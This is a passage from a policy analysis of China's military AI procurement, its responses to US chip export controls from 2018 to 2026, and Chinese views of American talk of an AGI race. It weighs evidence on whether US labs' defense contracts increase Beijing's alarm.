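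China might also copy the arrangement behind a lab's defense contract, a third possible effect that neither of the two views includes. If PLA planners see OpenAI working for the Pentagon and decide that the arrangement looks efficient, they might sign similar deals with Chinese labs without becoming any more afraid of the United States. The military competition would still speed up, and an outside observer could easily mistake the imitation for alarm. A lab that wants to slow the competition would therefore have reason to care about the example it sets, even if Beijing's opinion of American intentions never changed.

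### What Chinese experts feared and what they wanted to build

*Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 58 journal articles written between 2016 and 2020 by PLA officers, defense engineers and academics at leading universities. These experts expected AI to make nuclear and conventional deterrence less stable. They worried that American advances could overwhelm Chinese air defenses, expose China's command systems to attack, or leave Beijing less time to respond to a strike.

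Chinese experts worried about an AI-guided long-range anti-ship missile, software that automatically finds and exploits security flaws, and programs for training and advising commanders. Their worry about automated hacking came years before a commercial American model was good at it.

The experts also tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. CSET compares this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. Someone who already thought in 2020 that the American military was full of advanced AI would have learned less from the 2025 contracts. But Chinese experts who tend to exaggerate could also read far too much into a contract that mostly pays for help with paperwork. CSET's descriptions of American and Chinese capabilities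 are now out of date, but Chinese experts could easily still be overestimating American military AI.

Chinese experts often cited the gap with the United States as a reason to spend more on AI, so some of their alarm may have been an argument for funding.

Others wrote more about China's own shortcomings. Bresnick (2024), in *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. The writers feared that the PLA was behind the American military, and complained of poor military data, inadequate sensors, weak testing and AI systems too unreliable to trust in combat. Several thought such systems could start or escalate a war by accident. Because Bresnick chose the 59 articles for their discussion of obstacles, they do not show how common these doubts were in the wider debate.

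By 2023, military AI had become a routine subject in PLA Daily, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Koichiro Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's army, reviewed all of the newspaper's articles on military theory from that year, about 370 in total, and found that 132 of them, more than a third, dealt with the military use of AI. Forty discussed decision-making, 27 unmanned weapons, 14 operations to influence how people think, and 10 battlefield awareness.

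Many of these articles used American civilian products to illustrate what AI could do in war. The writers proposed that models like ChatGPT could pull intelligence from public sources, draft plans, write training scenarios, produce disinformation and generate control code for robots. One argument was that a model able to beat 90 percent of the people taking the American bar exam might soon outperform most commanders as well. Writers still often cited AlphaGo seven years after its match against Lee Sedol.

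Other writers in PLA Daily pointed out that language models gave "random answers" about military matters missing from their training data, and that an enemy could corrupt the data. They were judging the models of 2023, which are far behind current ones. Takagi concludes that the PLA understood the risks and pressed ahead because it expected AI to create new forms of war.

PLA writers treated ChatGPT as military technology even though OpenAI still banned military uses of its models at the time. This is probably the best evidence in these studies that banning military use does little to make a lab's models look civilian. But again, the writers were mainly describing what the PLA could do with such a model, and they could have thought the same of a model from a company they trusted completely.

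In *ChatGPT as a security threat*, a follow-up to the Lancaster study, Zeng (2025) finds that the success of ChatGPT, a civilian chatbot, made Chinese observers anxious about losing ground to the United States and about threats to the Communist Party's ideology and hold on power. The government responded by regulating generative AI at home while supporting Chinese developers.

### What the PLA bought in 2023 and 2024

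PLA procurement notices show which of these ideas the military was willing to pay for. An early CSET report counted nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts that the PLA and state-owned defense companies awarded in 2020. The two larger studies published since then cover January 2023 to December 2024.

For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices in which the PLA announced the winner of an AI-related contract. They searched for keywords, had a language model sort the results, and checked some of the sorting by hand. They define AI broadly, including virtual reality, data collection and logistics systems as well as language models and autonomous vehicles.

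The 2,090 notices that state a price add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The four Pentagon agreements of July 2025 had a higher combined ceiling, $800 million, but the comparison is rough. A ceiling is the most that can be spent, not the amount spent, and the Chinese total leaves out classified contracts, which probably include the most important ones.

1,560 organizations won at least one contract. State-owned companies and research institutes with old ties to the military made up 11 of the top 15. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations that won two or more were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. The PLA was therefore already buying AI from China's commercial sector before the Pentagon's larger agreements with American labs.

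The number of award notices the PLA published also rose by about 20 percent, from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although the report gives the rise as 16 percent. Their stated value rose by 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. Some notices from early 2023 are missing, so McFaul and colleagues do not draw firm conclusions about the trend.

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied an earlier stage of buying, when PLA units describe what they want and invite bids. They gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests and reported on those related to command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. They did not count requests by type, because many were vague or covered several tasks, so their conclusions about priorities come from reading the requests rather than from statistics.

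The requests ranged widely. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances greater than 200 miles. Another asked for a "fake sample library" of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages for producing deepfakes. Others wanted software to identify submarines by sound, work out the orbits of satellites, or find backdoors in Chinese networks. Many budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests that the PLA was trying out many ideas and expected some to fail.

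Probasco and colleagues see a clear emphasis by the PLA on countering American strengths, especially at sea and in space. The PLA wanted to find American ships and submarines and to interfere with satellites. These are responses to American military power, but mostly to parts of it that have nothing to do with frontier AI, such as quiet submarines, which the United States had long before such AI existed.

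### What the timing can show

Every purchase in these two studies came before July 2025. The PLA was already buying a lot of AI, and probably more over time, before the Pentagon signed its large agreements with the labs. So the agreements did not start China's military AI program and were not needed for it to grow.

According to the military-integration view, the contracts add to Chinese alarm. The records end in December 2024, so they cannot show an increase that came later. They do cover the first few weeks after Meta and Anthropic opened their models to American defense agencies in November 2024, but any response in purchases would have taken longer than that.

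A fair test would compare the number of awards with the earlier trend. If awards had kept growing by 20 percent a year, the PLA would have published about 1,500 between May and December 2025. A total of 2,500 would suggest that something had changed, but the cause would be hard to identify because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a powerful reasoning model that anyone could download, in January 2025. R1 gave PLA units a good domestic model to buy products for, and they would probably have bought more that year even if the Pentagon had signed no contracts with AI companies.

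### Purchases around and after July 2025

The most useful evidence from this later period comes from McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published in April 2026. They draw on PLA requests up to 2026, although they give examples and not monthly totals. Several of the requests are close enough to the Pentagon agreements to compare the dates:

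| Date | PLA request | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Supercomputer time, with Nvidia V100 or A100 chips | |
| November 2024 | | Meta and Anthropic open their models to American defense agencies |
| January 2025 | | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| March 2025 | A cyber training system that connects to DeepSeek and offers "intelligent attack" | |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, for sensor research with DeepSeek and Alibaba models | |
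| July 2025 | A server with Nvidia H20 chips, for simulations | The Pentagon announces agreements with four American labs |
| August 2025 | A DeepSeek system for translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison | |

PLA units had been asking for systems similar to the one in the August request since at least March, before the Pentagon hired American labs in July for what looks like the same kind of work. The August request also followed the Pentagon's announcement by a few weeks at most, which left little time to prepare it in response. Military use of DeepSeek had begun before the July agreements too. Recorded Future (2025), a cybersecurity company, reported in June that a Chinese contractor claimed to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for analyzing public information.

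*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of PLA procurement documents that called for DeepSeek by name in the six months to late October 2025. In an investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post, Reuters saw a dozen tenders from that year that named DeepSeek and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters also reported that DeepSeek notices became more frequent during the year.

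The military-integration view predicts an increase in notices over the second half of 2025, but an increase is also to be expected after the release of a popular model, as units hear about it and suppliers build products around it. Cheung and Lau do not count notices from before and after July separately, so their total cannot be used to tell the two explanations apart.

PLA researchers gave practical reasons for using DeepSeek. It needed less computing power, ran on Chinese chips and reduced dependence on Western suppliers. They also thought a compact version could work on drones and other equipment that loses its connection in battle. Their objections were practical too. Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defense academy considered DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small vehicles, while a smaller DeepSeek model reasoned less well and sometimes chose targets too aggressively. The emphasis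 on Chinese chips fits the view that China reacts to American AI capability and chip controls, since American export controls are one reason to want Chinese chips.

None of the requests that McFaul and Bresnick describe mentions an American lab's defense contract. This is only weak evidence against the military-integration view, since buyers need not give their reasons in a tender. The American company the requests do name is Nvidia, whose chips the PLA wanted to use.

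It is too early to see any effect of the Pentagon agreements on China's major weapons, because weapons take longer to develop than software. At a military parade in September 2025, China displayed unmanned ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and combat aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder. The parade came about seven weeks after the agreements, but the PLA must have ordered this equipment years earlier.

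### Reasons at home

China would probably be building military AI even if American labs had stayed out of defense work. Its leaders had long aimed to modernize the PLA first with machinery and then with information technology, and by 2017 they had added AI as a third, overlapping stage. At that year's Communist Party congress, Xi Jinping told the armed forces to complete the basics of the first stage by 2020 and to move faster on the third. The Party also wants the PLA to be essentially modern by 2035 and "world-class" by the middle of the century. Officers need to buy AI to meet these deadlines, whether or not OpenAI works for the Pentagon. Bresnick reports that senior officers also see AI as a rare chance to overtake the United States instead of following the same path more slowly.

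Military-civil fusion also predates the frontier labs. McFaul and colleagues trace it to the late 1970s, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged defense companies to make civilian products, and Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007. Suppliers have their own reasons to take part. A company that completes a public contract may get invitations to bid for secret ones, which can be more profitable, and registered military suppliers can receive government subsidies.

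Taiwan explains much of what the PLA wants to buy. The Chinese navy would need to locate American ships and submarines to invade or blockade the island, and the requests for software that detects both fit that purpose. Chinese planners would want this software even if they were certain that American submarines would never use frontier models.

Other requests have little to do with any foreign enemy. Probasco and colleagues suggest the PLA distrusts its own officers' judgment and values AI advice for commanders partly for that reason. Some units wanted to scan phones for evidence of gambling, possibly to monitor their own soldiers. Others asked for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet.

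These domestic causes weaken the case that defense contracts drive Chinese purchases, but the United States influences them too. The older stages of the modernization plan are partly a response to American power. Wood (2016), in *Chinese Perceptions of the “Third Offset Strategy”*, explains that the PLA's goals for 2020 assumed technology that could cope with the precision warfare the United States had demonstrated in the first Gulf War. That war was still shaping Chinese plans 25 years later. Taiwan, too, is a military problem for Beijing largely because American forces might defend it.

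American military adoption of AI may now be having a similar influence. In June 2026, a month after the Pentagon's agreements for classified networks, Peking University scholar Qi Haotian wrote in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that Washington is speeding up its use of AI to keep its advantage on future battlefields, and that Xi has repeatedly called for faster intelligentization. Defense contracts are one way the United States puts AI into military use, so Chinese planners could react to the overall trend without caring much about any single agreement.

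## How has Beijing answered the chip export controls?

Nvidia was the American company that PLA buyers named in their requests, and China's ministries have also paid close attention to chips. Since 2018 they have responded to American limits with protests, subsidies, new laws and bans on mineral exports. Some of these responses were expensive, but that alone doesn't show why Beijing chose them. A government can retaliate because it is frightened, because its companies have lost money, or because it wants something to trade away later, and it could impose the same export ban for all three reasons.

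### ZTE and the October 2022 rules

In April 2018 the United States barred ZTE, then China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, from buying American chips. ZTE had illegally sold equipment containing American technology to Iran and then broken the terms of its settlement, offenses unrelated to AI or the Chinese military. Its production and sales stopped, and within months the fast-growing company was close to bankruptcy. Donald Trump rescued it after a personal request from Xi Jinping.

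*China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, treats this as when China's leaders began to see chips mainly as a matter of national security. That July, the science ministry's newspaper ran a series on 35 "chokepoint" technologies that foreign countries could cut off, seven of them directly related to semiconductors. In November, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told national leaders that China must avoid "repeating this disaster".

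The national chip fund, which started with $21 billion in 2014, received another $35 billion in 2019, and local governments set up funds worth $25 billion more. Subsidies shifted from the most profitable products to those China could not make itself. Chinese companies also bought far more chips and machines than they needed, in case Washington cut them off.

Washington blacklisted Huawei in May 2019, and about two weeks later China announced its own blacklist of "unreliable" foreign companies. In April 2020 Xi told a Party commission that China should make foreign supply chains more dependent on it, to gain "powerful countermeasures and deterrent capabilities" against a supply cutoff.

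The October 7, 2022 rules covered every buyer in China and went much further than the sanctions on ZTE. Older controls had let China advance as long as it stayed behind, but the new rules set its leading chip companies back by years. Washington also meant to keep the performance limits fixed, so that the gap would widen as chips elsewhere improved.

China's first response to the controls was mild given their size. It complained in diplomatic meetings, brought a case at the World Trade Organization, and reportedly considered more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion) in new subsidies, though Bloomberg soon reported that the subsidy plan was paused. CSIS argues that the response was mild because most of it was already under way. An American official told its researchers that even before the rules, "on a scale of one to ten, China was already an eleven" in its efforts to remove American and allied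 technology from its chip supply.

### Micron, metals and magnets

China retaliated more directly in 2023. In March Chinese regulators opened a security review of Micron, an American memory chip maker, and in May they told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying its products. Micron warned investors that it could lose a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. In August China began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium, metals used in chips and military electronics.

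The United States extended its controls that October, closing loopholes around chips it considered critical for military advantage, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Three days later China announced new license requirements for graphite, a battery material.

On December 2, 2024, Washington blacklisted another 140 companies and restricted the fast memory that AI chips need. China's commerce ministry answered the next day with Announcement No. 46. Its first clause bans exports of dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes. Under the second, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), China would "in principle" allow no exports to the United States of dual-use goods related to gallium, germanium, antimony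 and superhard materials, and would check graphite buyers more strictly. A month earlier, the US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete ban on gallium and germanium would lower American output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent.

Rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, gave China more leverage. China restricted exports of several of them in April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, not to any chip rule. In May, Ford stopped production at a Chicago car plant for a week because it had run out of magnets. Chinese suppliers lost business too, as China's magnet exports that month were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier.

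On September 29, 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. This "affiliates rule" covered subsidiaries that had been free to buy American goods. On October 9 China announced that foreign manufacturers would need its permission to export products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff the following day.

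Three weeks later Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a deal, described in the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year, and China suspended its October controls worldwide. China also promised general licenses for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which effectively lifted some restrictions dating from 2023. Most of the October controls had not yet taken effect, so the threat of them was enough to get an American export rule suspended, which years of protest had not done.

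### The disputes of 2026

In June 2026 the Pentagon added more Chinese firms to its list of "military companies", businesses it believes are working with the PLA. Since the end of that month, American law has barred the Pentagon from signing contracts with listed companies. China's commerce ministry responded on June 13 by accusing Washington of ignoring what Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing in May and of abusing state power to suppress Chinese firms (Zhang, 2026, *China firmly opposes US listing certain Chinese firms as 'military companies'*).

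Six weeks before that reply, the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight American technology companies for its classified networks. The ministry could have pointed out that the United States was doing what it accused Chinese companies of doing, but it complained instead about trade, supply chains and unfair treatment. This is some evidence that the Pentagon agreements were not Beijing's main concern, though the commerce ministry is also the part of the government least likely to bring them up.

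The disputes then moved from chips to AI companies. In July American officials were reportedly considering sanctions on Chinese firms over distillation, the training of a model on the answers of another company's model. China Daily's *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called this "AI hegemony" and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry also cited nearly 200 American startups that wanted to keep using China's open models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that in September the National Security Agency and other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models.

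Two more measures became public on October 19. A Department of Homeland Security order dated July 24 told civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology and stop buying it (EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026)). The United States also sanctioned five Chinese companies and investment funds connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom an American jury had convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. The ministry responded that China's achievements have "nothing to do with" theft (ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)).

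Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) described the DeepSeek order as a ban on AI products from Chinese companies in general, although the order targeted only DeepSeek and products built on its models.

On November 16 BIS issued a new chip rule that treats remote access to restricted chips as an export. Chinese companies had been renting these chips in foreign data centers. The rule applies to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licenses, because the commerce secretary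 considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal.

The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers delayed or canceled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion," according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) carried the commerce ministry's statement.

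The commerce ministry ended each of its four replies with a threat:

| Reply | American measure | What China would do |
|---|---|---|
| June 13 | The Pentagon's list of military companies | Take "resolute and strong countermeasures" |
| July 27 | Possible sanctions over distillation | Take all necessary measures |
| October 20 | The DeepSeek order and the sanctions on five firms | Take "all necessary measures" |
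| November 17 | The rule on remote access to chips | Take "countermeasures" if Washington persisted |

The ministry seems to have taken the Pentagon's list and the new chip rule more seriously than the other two, because it threatened "countermeasures" in response to them, which is more definite than "necessary measures". Its protests were otherwise similar, even though losing rented computing power abroad matters far more to China than a ban on one company's chatbot in government offices.

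China's next moves were conciliatory. On November 9, less than three weeks after the October threat, it extended the suspension of its controls on rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology (Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026)). It also extended the suspension of its export restrictions on 16 American entities (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)). On November 24, a week after the ministry had threatened countermeasures over remote access, China extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony.

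Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen between those dates, on the day the remote-access rule took effect. Neither government gave way on technology, though *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding, a brief hug and Xi's rare gesture of greeting Trump at the airport.

### The rules in force

Washington has loosened some chip controls while tightening others. In January 2026, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that officials would review sales of the Nvidia H200 and similar chips to China case by case. Among other conditions, the buyer must screen out unauthorized remote users, and a laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves the United States. In November, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*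 reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had been pressing staff to approve these sales faster.

Quartz (2026) reported guidance from May that the licensing requirement for other advanced chips covers any firm with a headquarters or parent company in China, even if its office or data center is abroad. Enforcement has been poor. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China.

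| Rule | Position on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|
| American licenses for advanced chips and chipmaking machines | In force since October 2022, with later extensions |
| American case-by-case review of H200-class chips | In force since January 2026 |
| American rule on remote access | In force since November 19, 2026; companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or cut off access |
| American affiliates rule | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
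| Chinese rare-earth controls of October 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to the American military | In force |

In January 2025, BIS announced a broader American plan to control chips and the weights, or internal numbers, of some closed AI models (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). The plan never took effect. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the plan and warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American law (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*).

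### "Containment, encirclement and suppression"

Chinese officials rarely accept that the controls are about security. They usually complain that Washington "generalizes" or "overstretches" the concept of national security so that it can treat ordinary business as a threat. The ministry used versions of this phrase in its statements about the Pentagon's list, the DeepSeek order and the remote-access rule. They accuse the United States of wanting to hold back China's economy and using the PLA as an excuse.

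In March 2023, five months after the October rules, Xi made the broader charge that Western countries led by the United States were engaged in "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China", and that this had created unprecedented challenges for the country's development. Yu (2024) writes in *China ‘under siege’*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, that this was the first time Xi had openly named the United States as the leader of an effort to contain China. In Yu's account, Xi was confident in 2019 that power was moving toward China, but his outlook became much gloomier in the early 2020s.

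Chen Yixin, who now runs the Ministry of State Security, was an early proponent of the gloomier view. He and Xi spoke of "three severe shocks": the pandemic, recession at home and economic competition with the United States. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, who advises the government on relations with Washington, was relatively optimistic in 2018 but in 2023 expected a long chill. Some scholars still see room for cooperation. Fu Mengzi, of a think tank affiliated with China's security apparatus, thought the two countries could work together on piracy, drugs, climate change and food security even if they could not soon escape their security dilemma.

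In this account, the chip controls are only one part of what Beijing calls containment, along with limits on market access and American efforts to organize allies. More recent disputes over AI models, including American limits on Chinese access to Claude Mythos, fit the same complaint. Yu also thinks domestic politics, long-term prosperity and national survival shape China's policy toward the United States more than anything Washington does. Xi's speech is therefore good evidence that by early 2023 he thought American intentions were hostile, but weak evidence that the chip rules had convinced him of this.

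Chinese diplomats have also brought the controls into talks about AI risk. On May 14, 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first official dialogue on AI. The White House said its delegation had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said both sides recognized the technology's risks, and that China had protested against American restrictions and suppression in the field. The two governments announced no joint commitments.

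At the Geneva talks, which were meant to address the dangers of AI, China publicized a grievance about access to technology. But its foreign ministry listed participants from civilian ministries and a Party office, and none from the PLA, so the Chinese side was not well placed to complain about American military AI. Meta and Anthropic did not open their models to American defense agencies until six months later. The talks cannot show how China ranked the controls against defense contracts for frontier models, because hardly any such contracts existed yet.

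China has kept talking with the United States about AI despite the controls. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China's commerce ministry asked Washington to make good use of the dialogue in its October protest over DeepSeek.

### Do the controls drive China's alarm?

The best evidence that the chip controls prompt a serious response from Beijing is how much China has spent and for how long. A third round of the national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in May 2024, more than either of the first two. China's restrictions on mineral exports reduced its own producers' sales and gave foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers. Governments do not usually spend this much and give up sales just to make a point. China also passed an export control law in 2020 and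 issued rules for dual-use goods in 2024, which will outlast any particular dispute.

The main objection to treating China's chip spending as a response to the controls is that China wanted its own chip industry long before Washington restricted AI chips. Its national chip fund dates from 2014. A 2015 roadmap for Made in China 2025, the government's plan for advanced manufacturing, aimed to replace most imports in key industries within ten years. If Beijing would have spent the money anyway, the spending is weak evidence of how the controls affected its view of the United States.

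This objection is only partly right. China sought self-sufficiency before the October 2022 rules, but the goal became urgent in response to earlier American sanctions. After the sanctions on ZTE, its purpose changed from economic development to protection against the United States, and China paid for products that made little commercial sense. CSIS's claim that China was already doing everything it could by 2022 also suits defenders of the October 2022 rules, because it implies that the rules provoked no additional effort. But even CSIS says the rules' timing, breadth and sophistication surprised China.

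In July 2025 the United States relaxed its controls and let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier limits. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia later that month to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials later discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. A government worried only about a shortage of compute would have welcomed the sales. Beijing may have been protecting Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers from competition, or it may have concluded that Washington could cut off any supplier at any time. If the second explanation is correct, the controls have had a lasting effect on how China sees American intentions, but Beijing's response to the H20 alone does not show which explanation is correct.

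Retaliation is an even less reliable measure of China's fear. The October 2022 controls threatened China more than later ones did, because they restricted the chips and machines behind advanced AI, including military AI. But China's largest response came after the affiliates rule of September 2025, which mostly closed a gap in the existing blacklists. By then China had a stronger bargaining position, because it had become clear that spring that car factories could not run without Chinese magnets. Xi had called for this kind of leverage five years earlier, and China used it to win a concession within a month.

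China may also have retaliated weakly in 2022 because it lacked the means. Its rules for controlling dual-use exports took effect only on December 1, 2024, two days before Announcement No. 46. The weak response therefore doesn't show whether Beijing was afraid. But bargaining explains 2026 better than fear does. If officials had seen the remote-access rule as an urgent danger, they could have let the mineral ban return on November 28 by doing nothing. Instead, they extended the suspension to protect the truce.

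The controls clearly changed what China buys, builds and subsidizes. It is much less certain that they changed its estimate of how likely the United States was to use AI against it in a war. A Chinese planner could be sure that Washington wants to keep China poor but undecided about whether Washington is preparing to attack, and a lab's contract with the Pentagon would still give that planner new evidence. A planner who sees economic containment and preparation for war as parts of one plan, as Xi's word "encirclement" suggests, would have largely settled the question more than two years before the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements for frontier models.

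### Are chip controls a civilian measure?

Washington has never described its chip controls as a civilian matter, though contrasting them with defense contracts makes them sound like one. It justified the October 2022 rules by citing the PLA's use of advanced chips in weapons and military decision-making. The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips still refers to BIS's requirement that uses and users be nonmilitary, and the remote-access rule identifies its targets using a list of countries under arms embargo.

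Beijing can therefore reasonably read the controls as a military act, an American attempt to keep China's armed forces weaker than those of the United States. This makes it harder to tell which view China's reaction supports. On the capability-and-chips view, the controls alarm China because they take compute away. But they also reveal American military intentions, which the military-integration view says China learns from defense contracts. If Chinese officers reacted to the controls because of their stated military purpose, then American intentions matter to them, and the controls may have revealed those intentions before the defense contracts did.

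China's public statements can't settle this because the government has reasons to deny that the controls have a military purpose. One is that WTO members may restrict trade to protect essential security interests, so China's case against the 2022 rules is stronger if security is only a pretext. Chinese companies with no military customers also lost access to the chips, so for them the controls really are economic.

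China's export rules treat American military users differently from American businesses. When China suspended the mineral ban in Announcement No. 46, it kept the ban on dual-use exports to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Beijing may regard the mineral ban as something to bargain with and the military ban as a security matter. The distinction is not perfect, because the 16 entities with suspended restrictions include a defense technology company, High Point Aerotechnologies.

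The rare-earth controls of October 2025 included a category for AI. Under the commerce ministry's Announcement No. 61, officials would generally refuse exports to foreign military users and decide case by case on exports for developing AI "with potential military uses". The announcement came three months after the Pentagon's July agreements with the labs but did not mention them. It grouped military AI with advanced chips, much as American rules do, so Chinese officials were probably copying Washington's controls rather than reacting to the agreements.

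Still, the distinction gives the military-integration view some support, because a Chinese official deciding whether an American buyer is a military user would have reason to look at its defense contracts. The effect on a frontier lab would be small, since labs buy finished chips and rent data centers, and their suppliers are the companies that need Chinese gallium and rare earths.

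## Does American talk of an AGI race alarm Beijing?

American talk of a race to AGI can alarm Beijing only by changing what Chinese officials expect the United States to do, whereas chip controls cost Chinese companies money from the day they take effect.

### What Americans have said

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A month later, Katzke and Futerman judged in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that such ideas had not yet had much influence on American military or industrial policy.

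Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the military supplier Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". OpenAI's advice on the administration's AI policy mentioned China more than 30 times.

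The US government talks the same way. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's later, shorter version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

American officials mean different things by the race. Some of Joe Biden's officials feared that the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead permanently. Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington wants to build machines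 smarter than people, that it wants a bigger share of the world market, or that it is only using a slogan.

### One Chinese term with two meanings

Analysts disagree about whether China's leaders take AGI seriously, and much of the disagreement is about translation. The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, a system that handles many tasks instead of one.

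In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025), Matthew Johnson argues that the Chinese Communist Party has turned AGI from a distant research aim into a central goal. The term appears in China's 2017 AI plan. In 2020 the city of Beijing backed a new institute for general AI, and in 2023 it published measures for "exploring new paths" toward general AI. Other local governments held competitions and paid subsidies. In April 2025 Xi Jinping urged the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, to "win the advantage" in AI. That August the State Council's "AI+" plan set AI targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson thinks that spreading AI through the economy and pursuing AGI are parts of one strategy, so a focus on adoption doesn't show that China is indifferent to AGI.

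That may be right, but the most authoritative texts in Johnson's account do not use the term AGI. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, points out that the AI+ plan does not refer directly to AGI and that Xi did not mention it in April 2025. Johnson calls parts of the plan "AGI-adjacent" and Xi's remarks a "tacit endorsement", but these descriptions assume the link to AGI that Johnson needs to prove.

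Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reached the opposite conclusion in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025). They found that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target and that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubted it was imminent.

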